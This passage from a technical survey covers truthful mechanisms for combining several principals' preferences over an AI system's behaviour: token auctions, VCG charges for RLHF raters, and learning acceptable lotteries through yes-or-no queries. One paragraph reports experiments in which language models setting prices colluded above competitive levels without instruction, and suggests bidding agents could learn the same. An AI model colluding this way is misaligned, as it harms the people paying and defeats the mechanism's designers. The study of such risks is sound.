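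They also prove that ordinary RLHF produces such a model if labelers make no errors, the training questions match those the AI later faces, and each labeler has the same weight on every question. RLHF is then strategyproof. This need not conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues' results, because the methods they criticize estimate how strongly each labeler feels, combine the estimates and choose the policy with the highest score. In the analysis of ordinary RLHF, labelers report only which response they prefer, and the model samples its responses instead of always choosing the one with the higher score.

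Random dictatorship can still do badly when a minority has much more at stake. In the Pell Grant case, it would mention the grant 20% of the time and give students an average utility of 0.484, less than the 0.52 they would get from a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain.

They found no losses this severe in human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' responses. For kidneys and food, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed in how much they cared. For language models' responses, they fitted preferences for 2,387 annotators and found that random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and even the policy with the highest total utility left some people worse off than coin tosses would. The designer can prevent this by setting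 a minimum gain for each person and maximizing the total within those limits. However, this lowers the average gain and loses the guarantee of honesty, because the minimum depends on how strongly people say they feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

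## Truthfulness with payments

A principal loses nothing by exaggerating when no money changes hands. If the designer can charge principals for their influence, better rules than random dictatorship can be truthful. Two designs take lotteries as input and charge for influence. In a token auction, parties bid for influence over a text that their language models write together. The auction takes the parties' lotteries as known and assumes little about how they value the result. In a scheme for RLHF, raters report probabilities over answers and pay for the effect of their reports on the other raters. This scheme allows for raters misreporting their lotteries, but it relies on an exact assumption about how they value the result.

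### Bidding for influence over a text

In the token auction of Dütting and colleagues, each party supplies a language model and a single number as its bid. Given the text so far, each model produces a probability distribution over the next token. The auction pools these distributions, draws a token, and charges each party.

The designer doesn't ask how much each party values every possible pooled lottery. A language model can't provide this information, because it outputs only the lottery it prefers. Dütting and colleagues instead assume only that a party can rank some pairs of lotteries. Let p be the party's own lottery. The party prefers q to q′ if, for every token t,

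|q(t) − p(t)| ≤ |q′(t) − p(t)|

and q(t) and q′(t) do not lie on opposite sides of p(t). This is a partial order, which means that it leaves some pairs unranked. A party with p = (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), because both give the first token too much probability and (0.7, 0.3) does so by less. But the order doesn't rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2). The even split is closer to p, while (0.8, 0.2) gives more probability to the token that the party favours.

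The order suits a principal that wants its own lottery for its own sake, whether the principal measures distance by KL divergence or by absolute differences. Like the moving-phantom rules, the order doesn't suit a principal that maximizes expected utility, because that principal would prefer (0.8, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.3) if it liked the first token better.

Dütting and colleagues want a party to pay more exactly when it gets a better lottery. They also want the order never to reverse between a bid that gets a party a better result and one that gets it a worse result, whatever the other parties bid. They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one with a monotone pool, in which a higher bid never moves the result away from the bidder's lottery.

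The linear pool, with weights proportional to the bids, is monotone. As one party raises its bid, the pooled lottery moves in a straight line from the average of the other lotteries towards the party's own, so the gap between the pooled probability and the party's own shrinks for every token without changing sign.

The logarithmic pool is not monotone. Suppose two parties have the lotteries (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the first party bids nothing, the pool is the second party's lottery, and the first token has a probability of 0.5, as both want. If they bid equally, the geometric averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). The first party's bid has moved the probabilities of the other two tokens closer to what it wants, but moved the first token's probability away from the 0.5 it wants.

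In the paper's demonstration with advertisements for an airline and a resort, the choice of pool also affected whether a small bid could get a brand into the text. Under the linear pool, both brands appeared when the airline's share of the total bids was from 40% to 75%. Under the logarithmic pool, both appeared only at 45% and 50%. These results come from single texts at nine settings, and no one actually bid.

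### The second-price payment

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. Bidders have no reason to lie, because a bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do.

To apply this idea to lotteries, Dütting and colleagues take one party at a time and hold the other bids fixed. They call a token undersampled if it would have at most the probability the party wants when the party bids zero, and oversampled if it would have more. The auction then chooses the token by stable sampling:

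1. Draw a random number before looking at the party's bid.
2. Use it to select one oversampled token, one undersampled token, and a threshold.
3. Output the oversampled token if the bid is below the threshold, and the undersampled token otherwise.
4. Charge nothing for the oversampled token, and the threshold for the undersampled one.

The thresholds are set so that each token appears with its pooled probability. Dütting and colleagues prove that this is possible for every monotone pool.

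The expected payment follows from the thresholds. Let Q(b) be the total probability of the undersampled tokens when the party bids b. A party that pays a threshold θ would have missed the undersampled token at every bid from 0 up to θ, so the payment equals the length of that range. For any lower bid b′, the probability that the party gets an undersampled token at b but not at b′ is Q(b) − Q(b′). Adding up over all lower bids gives

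z(b) = ∫₀ᵇ [ Q(b) − Q(b′) ] db′

The difference Q(b) − Q(b′) is half the amount by which the higher bid reduces the sum of absolute differences from the party's lottery. The paper's closed form subtracts these sums in the wrong order, which would make the payments negative, but the steps of the proof are right. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

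Suppose two parties want opposite tokens and each bids 1. Under the linear pool, Q(b) = b / (1 + b), so each party expects to pay

1/2 − ∫₀¹ b′ / (1 + b′) db′ = ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.19

If getting its token is worth 1 to a party, and its rival bids 1, it does best by bidding 1:

| Bid | Probability of its token | Expected payment | Expected gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
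| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

In the medical example, if each of the three principals bids 1, the expected payments are 0.058 for the patients, 0.043 for the clinicians and 0.072 for the regulator. The regulator pays the most because its lottery is furthest from the average of the other two.

A single bid is truthful only if every switch from an oversampled to an undersampled token is worth the same to the party. Suppose the patients judge results by their original utilities, and one unit of utility is worth 1 in money. If they bid against only the clinicians, a higher bid replaces referrals with answers. Each replacement gains them 0.4, so their best bid is 0.4. If they bid against only the regulator, it replaces refusals with answers, and their best bid is 1. When both take part, the patients have to guess how much the others will bid.

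The auction also assumes that everyone knows the parties' lotteries, so a party can lie only through its bid. Without this assumption, a party could pay less for the same pool by misreporting its lottery. Suppose a party wants (0.6, 0.4) and its rival always wants the second token. If both bid 1, the pool is (0.3, 0.7) and the party expects to pay 0.116. If the party instead claimed to want only the first token and lowered its bid to 3/7, the pool would still be (0.3, 0.7), but the party would expect to pay only 0.057.

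Dütting and colleagues think parties are unlikely to manage to gain by misreporting, because language models are opaque and it is hard to see how distorting the probabilities of single tokens would lead to a better text. That is plausible for an advertiser's language model, but much less so for patients who report three probabilities, since they could easily work out which way to exaggerate.

### Charging raters for their effect on others

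Park and colleagues treat the lotteries as open to manipulation. In their version of RLHF, each rater reports a probability for every candidate answer to a question instead of picking one. The developer pools the reports, draws an answer from the pooled lottery, and uses direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer that answer to the alternative.

Their pools form a family in which an answer's probability is proportional to

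( Σ Pᵢ(a)^α )^(1/α)

where Pᵢ is rater i's report. Setting α to 1 gives the linear pool, and the limit as α approaches 0 is the logarithmic pool. As α goes to minus infinity, the pool takes the lowest probability that any rater gave each answer and rescales the results.

This last pool is easy to manipulate. Suppose one rater's true lottery over two answers is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pool is (1/3, 2/3). If the lone rater instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 2/15, and the pool becomes (0.6, 0.4), which is that rater's true lottery. This works regardless of how many other raters there are.

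To prevent manipulation, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a general method that charges people for the harm their reports do to others. They assume that a rater with the true lottery pᵢ has the utility

− d(pᵢ, x) − cᵢ

where x is the pooled lottery, d is a measure of distance such as the KL divergence, and cᵢ is the rater's payment. The developer chooses the x that minimizes the total distance from all the reports, and charges rater i

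cᵢ = Σ d(Pⱼ, x) − min over y of Σ d(Pⱼ, y)

Both sums run over the other raters j. The payment is the extra distance that the others suffer because rater i took part.

Honesty is then a rater's best strategy, whatever the others report. The subtracted term doesn't depend on rater i's report, so the rater wants to minimize their own distance plus the others' reported distances. If the rater reports honestly, the developer minimizes exactly this sum. If everyone is honest, the result also has the lowest possible total distance from the raters' true lotteries.

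Park and colleagues match each pool in the family to a distance it minimizes. This distance is KL(Pⱼ ‖ x) for the linear pool and KL(x ‖ Pⱼ) for the logarithmic pool, as derived earlier.

With the linear pool and the medical assistant's principals as raters, the patients pay 0.09, the clinicians 0.05 and the regulator 0.18. If the patients report (1, 0, 0), the KL divergence of their true lottery from the pool falls from 0.17 to 0.07, but their payment rises from 0.09 to 0.31, so exaggerating isn't worthwhile.

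The utility formula assumes that one unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to every rater. If it is worth 1.5 times as much to the patients, their best report is about (0.71, 0.26, 0.03) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Payments therefore bring back the need for a common unit of utility, now as a common price for distance.

A designer could ask the raters for this price as well. Under the general VCG mechanism, raters would do best by reporting their price and lottery honestly, and the result would be a linear pool weighted by the prices. This is the token auction's pool with different payments, and raters could no longer save money by exaggerating their lotteries. But the guarantee holds only if each rater's loss is a constant multiple of the KL divergence. Dütting and colleagues considered explicit value functions of this kind unrealistic for generated text, so they used a partial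 order.

Park and colleagues did not test the payments on people. Their experiments used existing comparisons and ratings of Reddit post summaries, so the raters did not report probabilities or pay anything.

### Later mechanisms for language models

Several later papers build on the token auction. Dütting and colleagues mention a follow-up by Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken (2024) that generates several texts from a reference model and gives bidders a reason to reveal their preferences truthfully. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of results researchers obtained with Google's AI, extends the equivalence theorem to bids that can be any real number. The original proof allows only fractions, because some preferences over an uncountable set of options can't be represented by numbers. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026)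 applies the approach to image generators, so that several advertisers can share one banner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that developers can tune such auctions by gradient-based learning, the method they use to train the models.

Other researchers reward truthful information instead of selling influence. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) considers sources that want a language model to include them in a summary. The system scores each source's reliability and rewards reliable sources with a higher chance of inclusion instead of money. If this chance rises linearly with the score, telling the truth is strictly the best strategy. A sharp cutoff also deters substantial lies, but only when the system has enough reports to separate honest sources from dishonest ones.

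In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), language models judge another model's answers, and their payments are rewards in a learning process. The rewards depend on the determinant of a table of how often each combination of judgments occurs. Suppose two models both say "correct" 40% of the time, both say "incorrect" 40% of the time, and disagree in each direction 10% of the time. The determinant is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. If one model flips a fifth of its judgments at random, the determinant falls to 0.09, and if that model always says "correct", it falls to zero. Models therefore get no reward for agreeing on a fixed answer, unlike in simpler schemes that reward agreement.

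The paper proves that, under mild assumptions and with at least two judges and four questions, honesty maximizes a model's expected reward whatever the other judges do. Its payment rule multiplies the determinants from two separate sets of questions to keep rewards from being negative. But a model that reversed all its judgments would change the sign of both determinants and earn the same reward as an honest one. This would be a serious weakness in a method for learning what principals want, because a reversed report is the most harmful kind.

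*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) uses wagers to combine models' predictions. Like the peer rewards, this method elicits forecasts or judgments, not preferences such as a principal's wish for more referrals.

### Wealth, collusion and patients

In a token auction, a richer party can buy more influence. Suppose two patients want opposite answers and would benefit equally, but money is worth ten times as much to the poorer one. The poorer patient therefore bids 0.1 while the richer one bids 1, and the poorer patient gets their preferred answer only 9% of the time. Dütting and colleagues contrast their auction with truthful rules for dividing budgets, which use no money and give every participant equal weight.

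This is hardly an objection in advertising, where companies already compete by paying. In other settings, economists have looked for alternatives to prices. According to Novikov, when money is worth more to some participants than to others, the best mechanism may ration goods or use other non-price tools.

A designer could also give everyone the same number of credits to spend across many questions. Patients could then bid more on the questions that matter most to them, and their wealth wouldn't affect how much they could bid. But the argument for truthful bidding assumes that unspent money has other uses. If leftover credits are worthless, patients should spend them all, and their best bid on one question depends on what they expect in later questions. Giving everyone equal credits is also a convention for comparing the strength of different people's preferences, much like scaling everyone's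 utilities from 0 to 1.

Charging raters creates a different problem because people with unusual views pay the most. The regulator pays more than three times what the clinicians pay because its report moves the pool furthest from what the others want. A developer can soften this by paying each rater a fixed wage and deducting the charge. The wage doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't affect the incentive to be honest.

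Both designs also require principals to express their wishes in money. A single bid is much easier to give than a complete utility function. Whitfill and Slocum's raters named amounts almost as quickly as they compared responses, though no money was at stake. But some principals do not spend their own money. A regulator's bid would depend on its government budget, which may have little to do with how dangerous a wrong answer is.

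Even principals who know what they would pay may not see why bidding that amount is best. Novikov notes that sealed-bid second-price auctions fail a stricter standard, under which the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of lying. Stable sampling helps because, once the random number is fixed, a principal faces only two possible tokens and pays only if its bid improved the result. However, Dütting and colleagues show that a single sampling procedure can't always work this way for all principals at once.

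Truthful auctions can also fail if the bidders cooperate. If both parties in the two-token example cut their bids from 1 to 0.1, the linear pool stays the same and their payments fall by 90%. They might not need to agree on this. Novikov describes experiments in which language models that set prices charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. AI agents that bid against each other for every token would have many opportunities to learn something similar.

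Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges on raters through taxes, or that AI companies could adjust raters' pay. Adjusting pay is easy to imagine, since many raters already work for money. Charges are harder to justify for patients and citizens. A patient who pays for more influence over a medical assistant also changes the answers other patients receive, and a tax on citizens with unusual opinions would resemble a fee for voting against the majority. Blair and Larson deliberately avoid bids and payments in their method for writing consensus statements, and choose texts by standards of fairness instead. Their approach is easier to justify for these groups, but it gives up the charge that makes exaggeration costly.

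## Asking which lotteries are acceptable

A designer who can't charge principals, or doesn't want to ask them for numbers, can propose lotteries and ask principals only whether each one is acceptable. The answers can show whether any lottery would satisfy everyone, and enough answers determine each principal's requirements. But an acceptable lottery can still be worse for every principal than some other lottery, and a principal can gain by pretending to be harder to satisfy.

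### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Someone selling a house may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this minimum an "aspiration level" and suggested that people raise it when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. He later called this way of choosing "satisficing".

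Choo and colleagues apply the idea to lotteries. Principal i has a utility uᵢ(a) for each action and a private minimum τᵢ, and accepts a lottery p exactly when

Σ p(a) · uᵢ(a) ≥ τᵢ

The minimum could be how well the current system does by the principal's own standard. The lotteries that a principal accepts form its acceptable set. The designer can't see the utilities or the minimum and can only ask whether a particular lottery is in the set. Computer scientists call this a membership query. Voters answer a similar question about single actions in approval voting, but here a principal can accept a mixture that includes actions it would reject on their own.

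The left side of the inequality is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the boundary of the acceptable set is flat. With three actions, the lotteries form a triangle, and a straight line separates the accepted ones from the rejected ones. With more actions, the boundary is a hyperplane and the accepted side is a halfspace. A principal who accepts two lotteries therefore accepts every mixture of them, and the same holds for rejection.

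The designer only needs to know which lotteries each principal accepts. This doesn't depend on the units of a principal's utility, so the designer can look for a lottery that everyone accepts without comparing utilities between principals.

### Finding one principal's boundary

Suppose the patients require an expected utility of at least 0.7. Their utilities for Answer, Refer and Refuse are still 1, 0.6 and 0. The designer knows only that all utilities and minimums are multiples of ε = 0.05. Some limit on precision is necessary, because finitely many yes-or-no answers can't identify an arbitrary real number. Choo and colleagues' routine, LearnHyperplane, then works as follows:

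1. Ask about each action on its own. The patients accept Answer and reject Refer and Refuse. (If they accepted all three, they would accept every lottery, and if they rejected all three, they would reject every lottery.)
2. Pick a rejected action, here Refuse, and search for the turning point between it and each accepted action. The patients reject 50% answers with 50% refusals, accept 75% answers, reject 62.5%, and so on. After ten questions, the turning point must lie between 69.92% and 70.02%.
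3. Pick an action that the patients accept with room to spare, here Answer, and do the same between it and each remaining rejected action. The patients accept a mixture of Answer and Refer once Answer has a probability of 25%.
4. Draw the line through the turning points.

The designer can round the first turning point to exactly 70% because every turning point is a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε, or 20. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/400 apart, so a short enough interval contains only one. The line through the two turning points gives the rule

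(10/7) · p(Answer) + (6/7) · p(Refer) ≥ 1

This took 3 + 10 + 10 = 23 questions. With m actions, the number of questions is on the order of m · log(1/ε).

The designer has learned the patients' utilities as well as the acceptable set. Multiplying the rule by 7/10 gives p(Answer) + 0.6 · p(Refer) ≥ 0.7. The coefficients are the patients' original utilities, on the scale where their worst action is worth 0 and their best 1, and 0.7 is their minimum. For a principal who follows expected utility theory, 23 yes-or-no answers can therefore reveal as much as a full utility function. One exception is a regulator that accepts only refusal with probability 1, because its answers never show whether it minds Answer more than Refer.

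### A lottery that everyone accepts

The designer could learn all three boundaries with 69 questions and then use linear programming to look for a lottery that satisfies them all. With Choo and colleagues' deterministic search, the designer learns boundaries only as needed. The designer proposes a lottery that fits every boundary learned so far, choosing the one with the most probability on the first action in a fixed list, then on the second, and so on. The designer then asks the principals whose boundaries are still unknown, one at a time, learns the boundary of the first who refuses, and makes a new proposal.

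Suppose the clinicians require 0.8 and the regulator 0.4. The expected utilities of the proposals are:

| Proposal (Answer, Refer, Refuse) | Patients (minimum 0.7) | Clinicians (minimum 0.8) | Regulator (minimum 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00, accept | 0.60, reject | Not asked |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.80, accept | 0.80, already known | 0.30, reject |
| 0.37, 0.58, 0.05 | 0.72, accept | 0.80, already known | 0.40, already known |

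The search finds the clinicians' boundary after the first proposal and the regulator's after the second. It takes 51 questions in total and never finds the patients' boundary.

With n principals, the search takes at most on the order of n² + n · m · log(1/ε) questions. The n² term arises because the designer may have to put each new proposal to every principal whose boundary is still unknown. When an acceptable lottery exists, any method that is always correct must ask every principal at least once, since a principal who was never asked might reject everything.

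A randomized version learns fewer boundaries when there are many principals and few actions. It learns the boundaries of a small random sample of principals, proposes a lottery that fits them, and asks every principal whether the lottery is acceptable. It then doubles the chance of sampling each principal who refused, and repeats. This works because a group of at most m principals determines the result, and every failed proposal makes at least one of them more likely to enter the next sample. The expected number of boundaries it learns is at most on the order of m³ · log n.

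Learning fewer boundaries does not always take fewer questions. With a million principals and three actions, the proof's upper bound on the average number of rounds needed to find an acceptable lottery is about 63, and each round involves asking every principal. Learning every boundary to a precision of 0.05 would take only 23 questions per principal. The actual number of rounds may be much lower than the bound, but the proof doesn't guarantee fewer questions in this case.

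If the regulator required 0.5 instead of 0.4, no lottery would satisfy everyone. The patients' and the regulator's expected utilities always add up to 1 + 0.2 · p(Refer). Their minimums would add up to 1.2, so the assistant would have to refer every time, but that gives the patients only 0.6, below their minimum of 0.7. These two requirements therefore conflict whatever the clinicians concede, which makes the patients and the regulator a certificate of the conflict. By Helly's theorem, whenever no lottery over m actions satisfies everyone, some group of at most m principals already has incompatible requirements. The designer can find such a group from the boundaries it has learned, without asking more questions.

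### Minimizing the number of rejections

When requirements conflict, a developer still has to deploy something, even if it is only the old system. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) look for the lottery that the fewest principals reject.

Their example changes the numbers in the earlier chatbot case. A strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests, while a lenient version has rates of 1% and 2%. Sending two thirds of conversations to the strict version gives rates of about 0.47% and 8.7%. This satisfies both a safety team that tolerates at most 0.5% harmful replies and a hospital that tolerates at most 9% refusals. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 87.5% of conversations must go to the strict version, but the hospital's limit allows at most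 70%.

With two versions, minimizing rejections is easy. Each principal accepts a range of shares, so the developer only has to find a share that lies in the most ranges. For any fixed number of versions, checking the points where boundaries meet solves the problem in polynomial time. Teh and Goldberg prove that the problem is APX-hard when the number of versions can grow, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest possible number of rejections, even when every requirement is known and all utilities are 0 or 1.

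The proof uses a known hard problem called vertex cover, which is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. Each of the network's q points becomes an action, and there is one spare action. For each point, one principal demands a probability of at least 1/q for that point's action. For each link, a large bloc of principals demands that the actions for its two endpoints get at most 1/q between them. The blocs are too large to disappoint, so at least one of the two principals at the ends of every link must be disappointed. The smallest set of disappointed principals is the smallest vertex cover.

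A developer with many customers can't ask them all. Suppose it samples k principals at random, learns their boundaries, and minimizes rejections among them. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of rejections in the whole population then exceeds the minimum by at most

8n · √( ( m · log(2ek/m) + log(8/δ) ) / k )

This error, as a share of the population, doesn't depend on n, so the same sample size works for a thousand customers and for a million. But the formula is very conservative. With three actions, it requires a sample of about 285,000 to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 10% of the principals.

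In simulations, much smaller samples were enough. Teh and Goldberg generated populations of 500 principals choosing among three actions. In every population, 85% of principals accepted a particular lottery that the researchers had planted. They did so either with clear margins or only narrowly. The table shows the average number of unnecessary rejections as a percentage of the population:

| Sample size | Clear margins | Narrow margins |
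|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.81% | 6.25% |
| 120 | 1.67% | 1.36% |
| 480 | 0.43% | 0.23% |

A sample of 120 therefore caused about eight unnecessary rejections on average. Small samples were riskier than the averages suggest, since one run in twenty with 30 principals and clear margins had an excess of more than 19%. The sample of 480 would typically include only about 309 different principals, well short of the whole population, because the same principal could be drawn repeatedly.

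These guarantees require random selection. Teh and Goldberg prove that, with three or more actions, a designer who always consults the same K principals and uses a deterministic method can end up with n − K more rejections than necessary, meaning that every unconsulted principal rejects the result. In the medical case, suppose everyone consulted accepts any mixture of Answer and Refer but no refusals. Their answers don't help the designer choose between Answer and Refer. If the designer chooses to always answer, the unconsulted principals might accept only referrals, and if the designer chooses anything else, they might accept only always answering. Either way, one of the two actions would have satisfied everybody.

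This is a worst case. A developer's usual advisers may well resemble its other customers, but the developer can't confirm this from the advisers' answers. When the researchers chose 100 of the 500 simulated principals at random, unnecessary rejections averaged only about eight, compared with a worst case of 400.

Random sampling suits principals who count equally, such as patients. A single regulator among a million patients would almost never enter the sample, and its rejection would count no more than one patient's. A designer who must comply with the regulator has to first exclude the lotteries that violate the regulator's limit, then choose the remaining lottery with the fewest rejections.

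### Minimizing the size of violations

Counting rejections ignores how badly a lottery misses a requirement. If the developer uses only the strict chatbot, the refusal rate for harmless requests is 12%. If it sends 87.5% of conversations to that chatbot, the rate falls to 10.75%. Each option gets one rejection, from the hospital, although the second is closer to the hospital's limit of 9%.

In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg instead minimize the size of the violations. They can't use the raw shortfall from a principal's minimum, because it depends on the principal's units. For example, suppose one principal values versions A and B at 1 and 0 and requires an average of at least 0.5, while another values them at 1 and 0.5 and requires at least 0.75. Both accept a mixture exactly when A gets at least half of the conversations. But if A gets 30%, the first falls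 short by 0.2 and the second by 0.1.

Teh and Goldberg therefore use the straight-line distance vᵢ from the proposed lottery to principal i's boundary, which is the same for both of these principals. They minimize

( (1/n) · Σ vᵢ^c )^(1/c)

where a principal who accepts the lottery contributes zero. With c = 1, this is the average violation, and a larger c gives more weight to the largest violations.

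The two objectives can recommend very different mixtures. In the example with the strict and lenient chatbots, the fewest principals object if the strict version gets between 62.5% and 70% of conversations, which only the regulator rejects, or at least 87.5%, which only the hospital rejects. With c = 2, the violation is smallest at 78.75%, halfway between the hospital's limit and the regulator's. At that share, the chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.37% of risky prompts and refuses 9.9% of harmless requests, so both the regulator and the hospital reject the mixture. This compromise makes sense if narrowly missing a limit does little harm, but not if it makes the system illegal. Teh and Goldberg recommend using constraints for requirements that must always hold, instead of trading them off.

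The distance between lotteries also determines how the method weighs the principals' concerns against each other. Moving 10% of conversations from one version to the other changes harmful replies by 0.08 percentage points and refusals by 1 point, so the method treats these two changes as equally serious. If the developer replaced the lenient version with another one, this weighting would change even though nobody had changed their view of harm or refusals.

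This objective is easier to optimize than the number of rejections, because it is convex once the designer knows the boundaries. But yes-or-no answers don't always reveal the distances. Many different boundaries fit the answers of the regulator that accepts only guaranteed refusal. Teh and Goldberg assume the largest distance that fits the answers, and prove that if an even number b of the n principals are like this regulator, no method can avoid a loss on the order of (b/n)^(1/c) in the worst case.

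A designer with a limited number of questions has to choose between asking more principals and asking each one more questions. Teh and Goldberg simulated 1,000 principals in five conflicting groups, with ten actions and 3,200 questions in total. Of the splits they tested, asking 80 principals 40 questions each worked best. The excess over the smallest possible violation was about six times as large when the designer learned the exact boundaries of five principals, or asked 320 principals ten questions each.

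### Exaggerated minimums

All three papers assume that principals answer honestly, but a principal can gain by rejecting lotteries it would actually accept. In the search described earlier, the regulator answered honestly and ended up with a lottery worth 0.40 to it, exactly its minimum. If it instead answers as if its minimum were 0.45, the search ends at 25% Answer and 75% Refer, which is worth 0.45 to it. The value to the patients falls from 0.72 to their minimum of 0.70, and the value to the clinicians rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

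If the regulator pretends to need 0.5, the search finds no acceptable lottery. Whether this bluff hurts the regulator depends on what happens next. If the assistant then stays off the market, patients get no answers or referrals from it. If the regulator values that outcome as highly as a refusal, it gets a utility of 1 and does best by rejecting every lottery. The patients would get 0, so they have the opposite incentive and may accept less than they really require.

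Minimizing rejections removes this veto, because a principal who rejects everything adds one rejection to every lottery, which doesn't affect the choice. A principal can still gain by exaggerating less, since this may shift the choice without making the principal impossible to satisfy. Minimizing distances rewards exaggeration more directly. In the chatbot example with c = 2, a regulator who pretends to accept only the strict version raises that version's share from 78.75% to 85%, and harmful replies fall from 0.37% to 0.32%.

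### Gains above the minimum

A principal who accepts two lotteries may still strongly prefer one of them. Suppose the minimums are 0.5 for the patients, 0.3 for the clinicians and 0.5 for the regulator, and the designer's list of actions starts with Answer. The search first tries always answering, which the regulator rejects. Once it has located the regulator's boundary, it tries an even gamble between Answer and Refuse, and everyone accepts. This gives the three principals 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, but always referring would have given them 0.6, 1 and 0.6.

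If Refer had been first on the list, the search would have proposed it immediately and stopped. The order of the list determines who benefits once everyone's minimum is met, and a poor order can leave every principal worse off than necessary. The designer could avoid that outcome by learning all three boundaries, which determine the principals' utilities except for their units, and rejecting any lottery if every principal prefers some other one. That requires more questions, and choosing among the remaining lotteries again requires some way to weigh one principal's gain against another's.

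### Risk attitudes and noisy answers

The assumption that acceptable sets are halfspaces doesn't require principals to be risk-neutral. A patient who especially fears a dangerous dose can assign a low utility to a version with unpredictable results. Averages such as the rate of harmful replies also fit the model exactly, because a mixture's rate is the average of its versions' rates.

The model fails when principals care about the randomness itself. A hospital might accept either chatbot version but reject a mixture because its staff need to know what to expect. LearnHyperplane would classify every mixture as acceptable because the hospital accepts both versions. Conversely, a hospital that wants to divide referrals 60/40 between two clinics would reject sending everyone to either one. LearnHyperplane would then classify every mixture as unacceptable, and the search would report that no acceptable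 lottery exists. A designer can test for both problems by asking the principal about a few mixtures that the model predicts they would accept or reject.

Mistakes in the answers are easier to handle if they are independent. Teh and Goldberg propose repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, their formula requires asking each question 21 times to learn the patients' boundary correctly with 95% confidence, so 23 questions become 483. Each answer might require a new evaluation or a meeting of reviewers, and people who remember their earlier answer may just repeat it. Experiments on random choice also found that people are least consistent when they are nearly indifferent, as a principal is between accepting and rejecting a lottery close to the boundary. The search for a turning point uses lotteries like these, so the error rate there could be much higher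 than average.

### Enough for most projects

*Satisfactory Budget Division* (Gourvès, Lampis and colleagues, 2025) defines satisfaction differently. Each person says how much of a shared budget each of m projects needs, and is satisfied if at least t projects receive that amount or more. In one example, four library employees divide a budget between books, DVDs and records, and no division gives every employee enough for two of the three. Carl wants 60% for books, 10% for DVDs and 30% for records. Giving books 30%, DVDs 60% and records 10% satisfies his three colleagues but not Carl, because only DVDs get as much as he wants.

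If each person needs enough for only half of the projects, at least one person's proposal satisfies more than half of the group. For any two people, one of them asks for at least as much as the other on at least half of the projects, so that person's proposal satisfies both. On average, then, a proposal satisfies at least half of the people other than its author, so some proposal must satisfy at least that many, plus its author.

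These acceptable sets aren't halfspaces. Carl would accept a lottery with 60% for books and 40% for DVDs, and also one with 70% for DVDs and 30% for records, but he would reject the average of the two lotteries, so LearnHyperplane would not work for him.

The model also suits budgets better than an AI's actions, because it assumes that extra money for a project does no harm. Suppose the patients ask for 60% answers, 30% referrals and 10% refusals, and count as satisfied if two of the three shares are at least as large as they asked for. An assistant that refers 30% of questions, refuses 70% and never answers would then satisfy them.

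### Agents that aim for a range

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design AI agents that themselves satisfice. An agent that maximizes a score may exploit errors in how the score measures what people want, often through extreme actions. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver instead evaluate the agent on several measures and have it keep its expected totals within a convex set of acceptable values, called the aspiration set.

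When the agent acts in several steps, it has to pass its aspiration from one step to the next. Suppose the only measure is clinician time, and the medical assistant should use an average of 4 minutes per question. It first asks the patient about other conditions. Half of the cases turn out to be complicated, and the assistant can then arrange for anything from 2 to 10 minutes. The other half are simple and allow 0 to 4 minutes. Before the assistant knows which kind of case it has, it can achieve any average from 1 to 7 minutes, and the target of 4 is in the middle of that range. It can then aim for the middle of the range in each kind of case, 6 minutes in complicated cases and 2 in simple ones, and the average is still 4.

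The limits that principals reveal through yes-or-no answers could define an aspiration set, such as at most 0.5% harmful replies and at most 9% refusals. The agent would then have many acceptable policies to choose from. Heitzig and colleagues use this freedom to apply further safety criteria that favour cautious behaviour. These criteria matter because an average doesn't rule out extremes. For example, an assistant could average 4 minutes per patient by giving some patients 10 minutes and many others none. The method also requires a model of how likely each consequence is, and if the model is wrong, the agent may unexpectedly break the limits.

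## Ranking whole policies by the share of alternatives they beat

Yes-or-no answers show which lotteries a principal accepts, but not how an accepted lottery compares with the AI's other options. Alamdari and colleagues measure this by the share of all possible policies that the principal likes less. Every principal's share is a percentage, so a designer can compare shares across principals without choosing a unit of utility. But the shares depend on how the designer describes the alternatives, and listing the same action twice can change which policy wins.

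### Shares of a triangle

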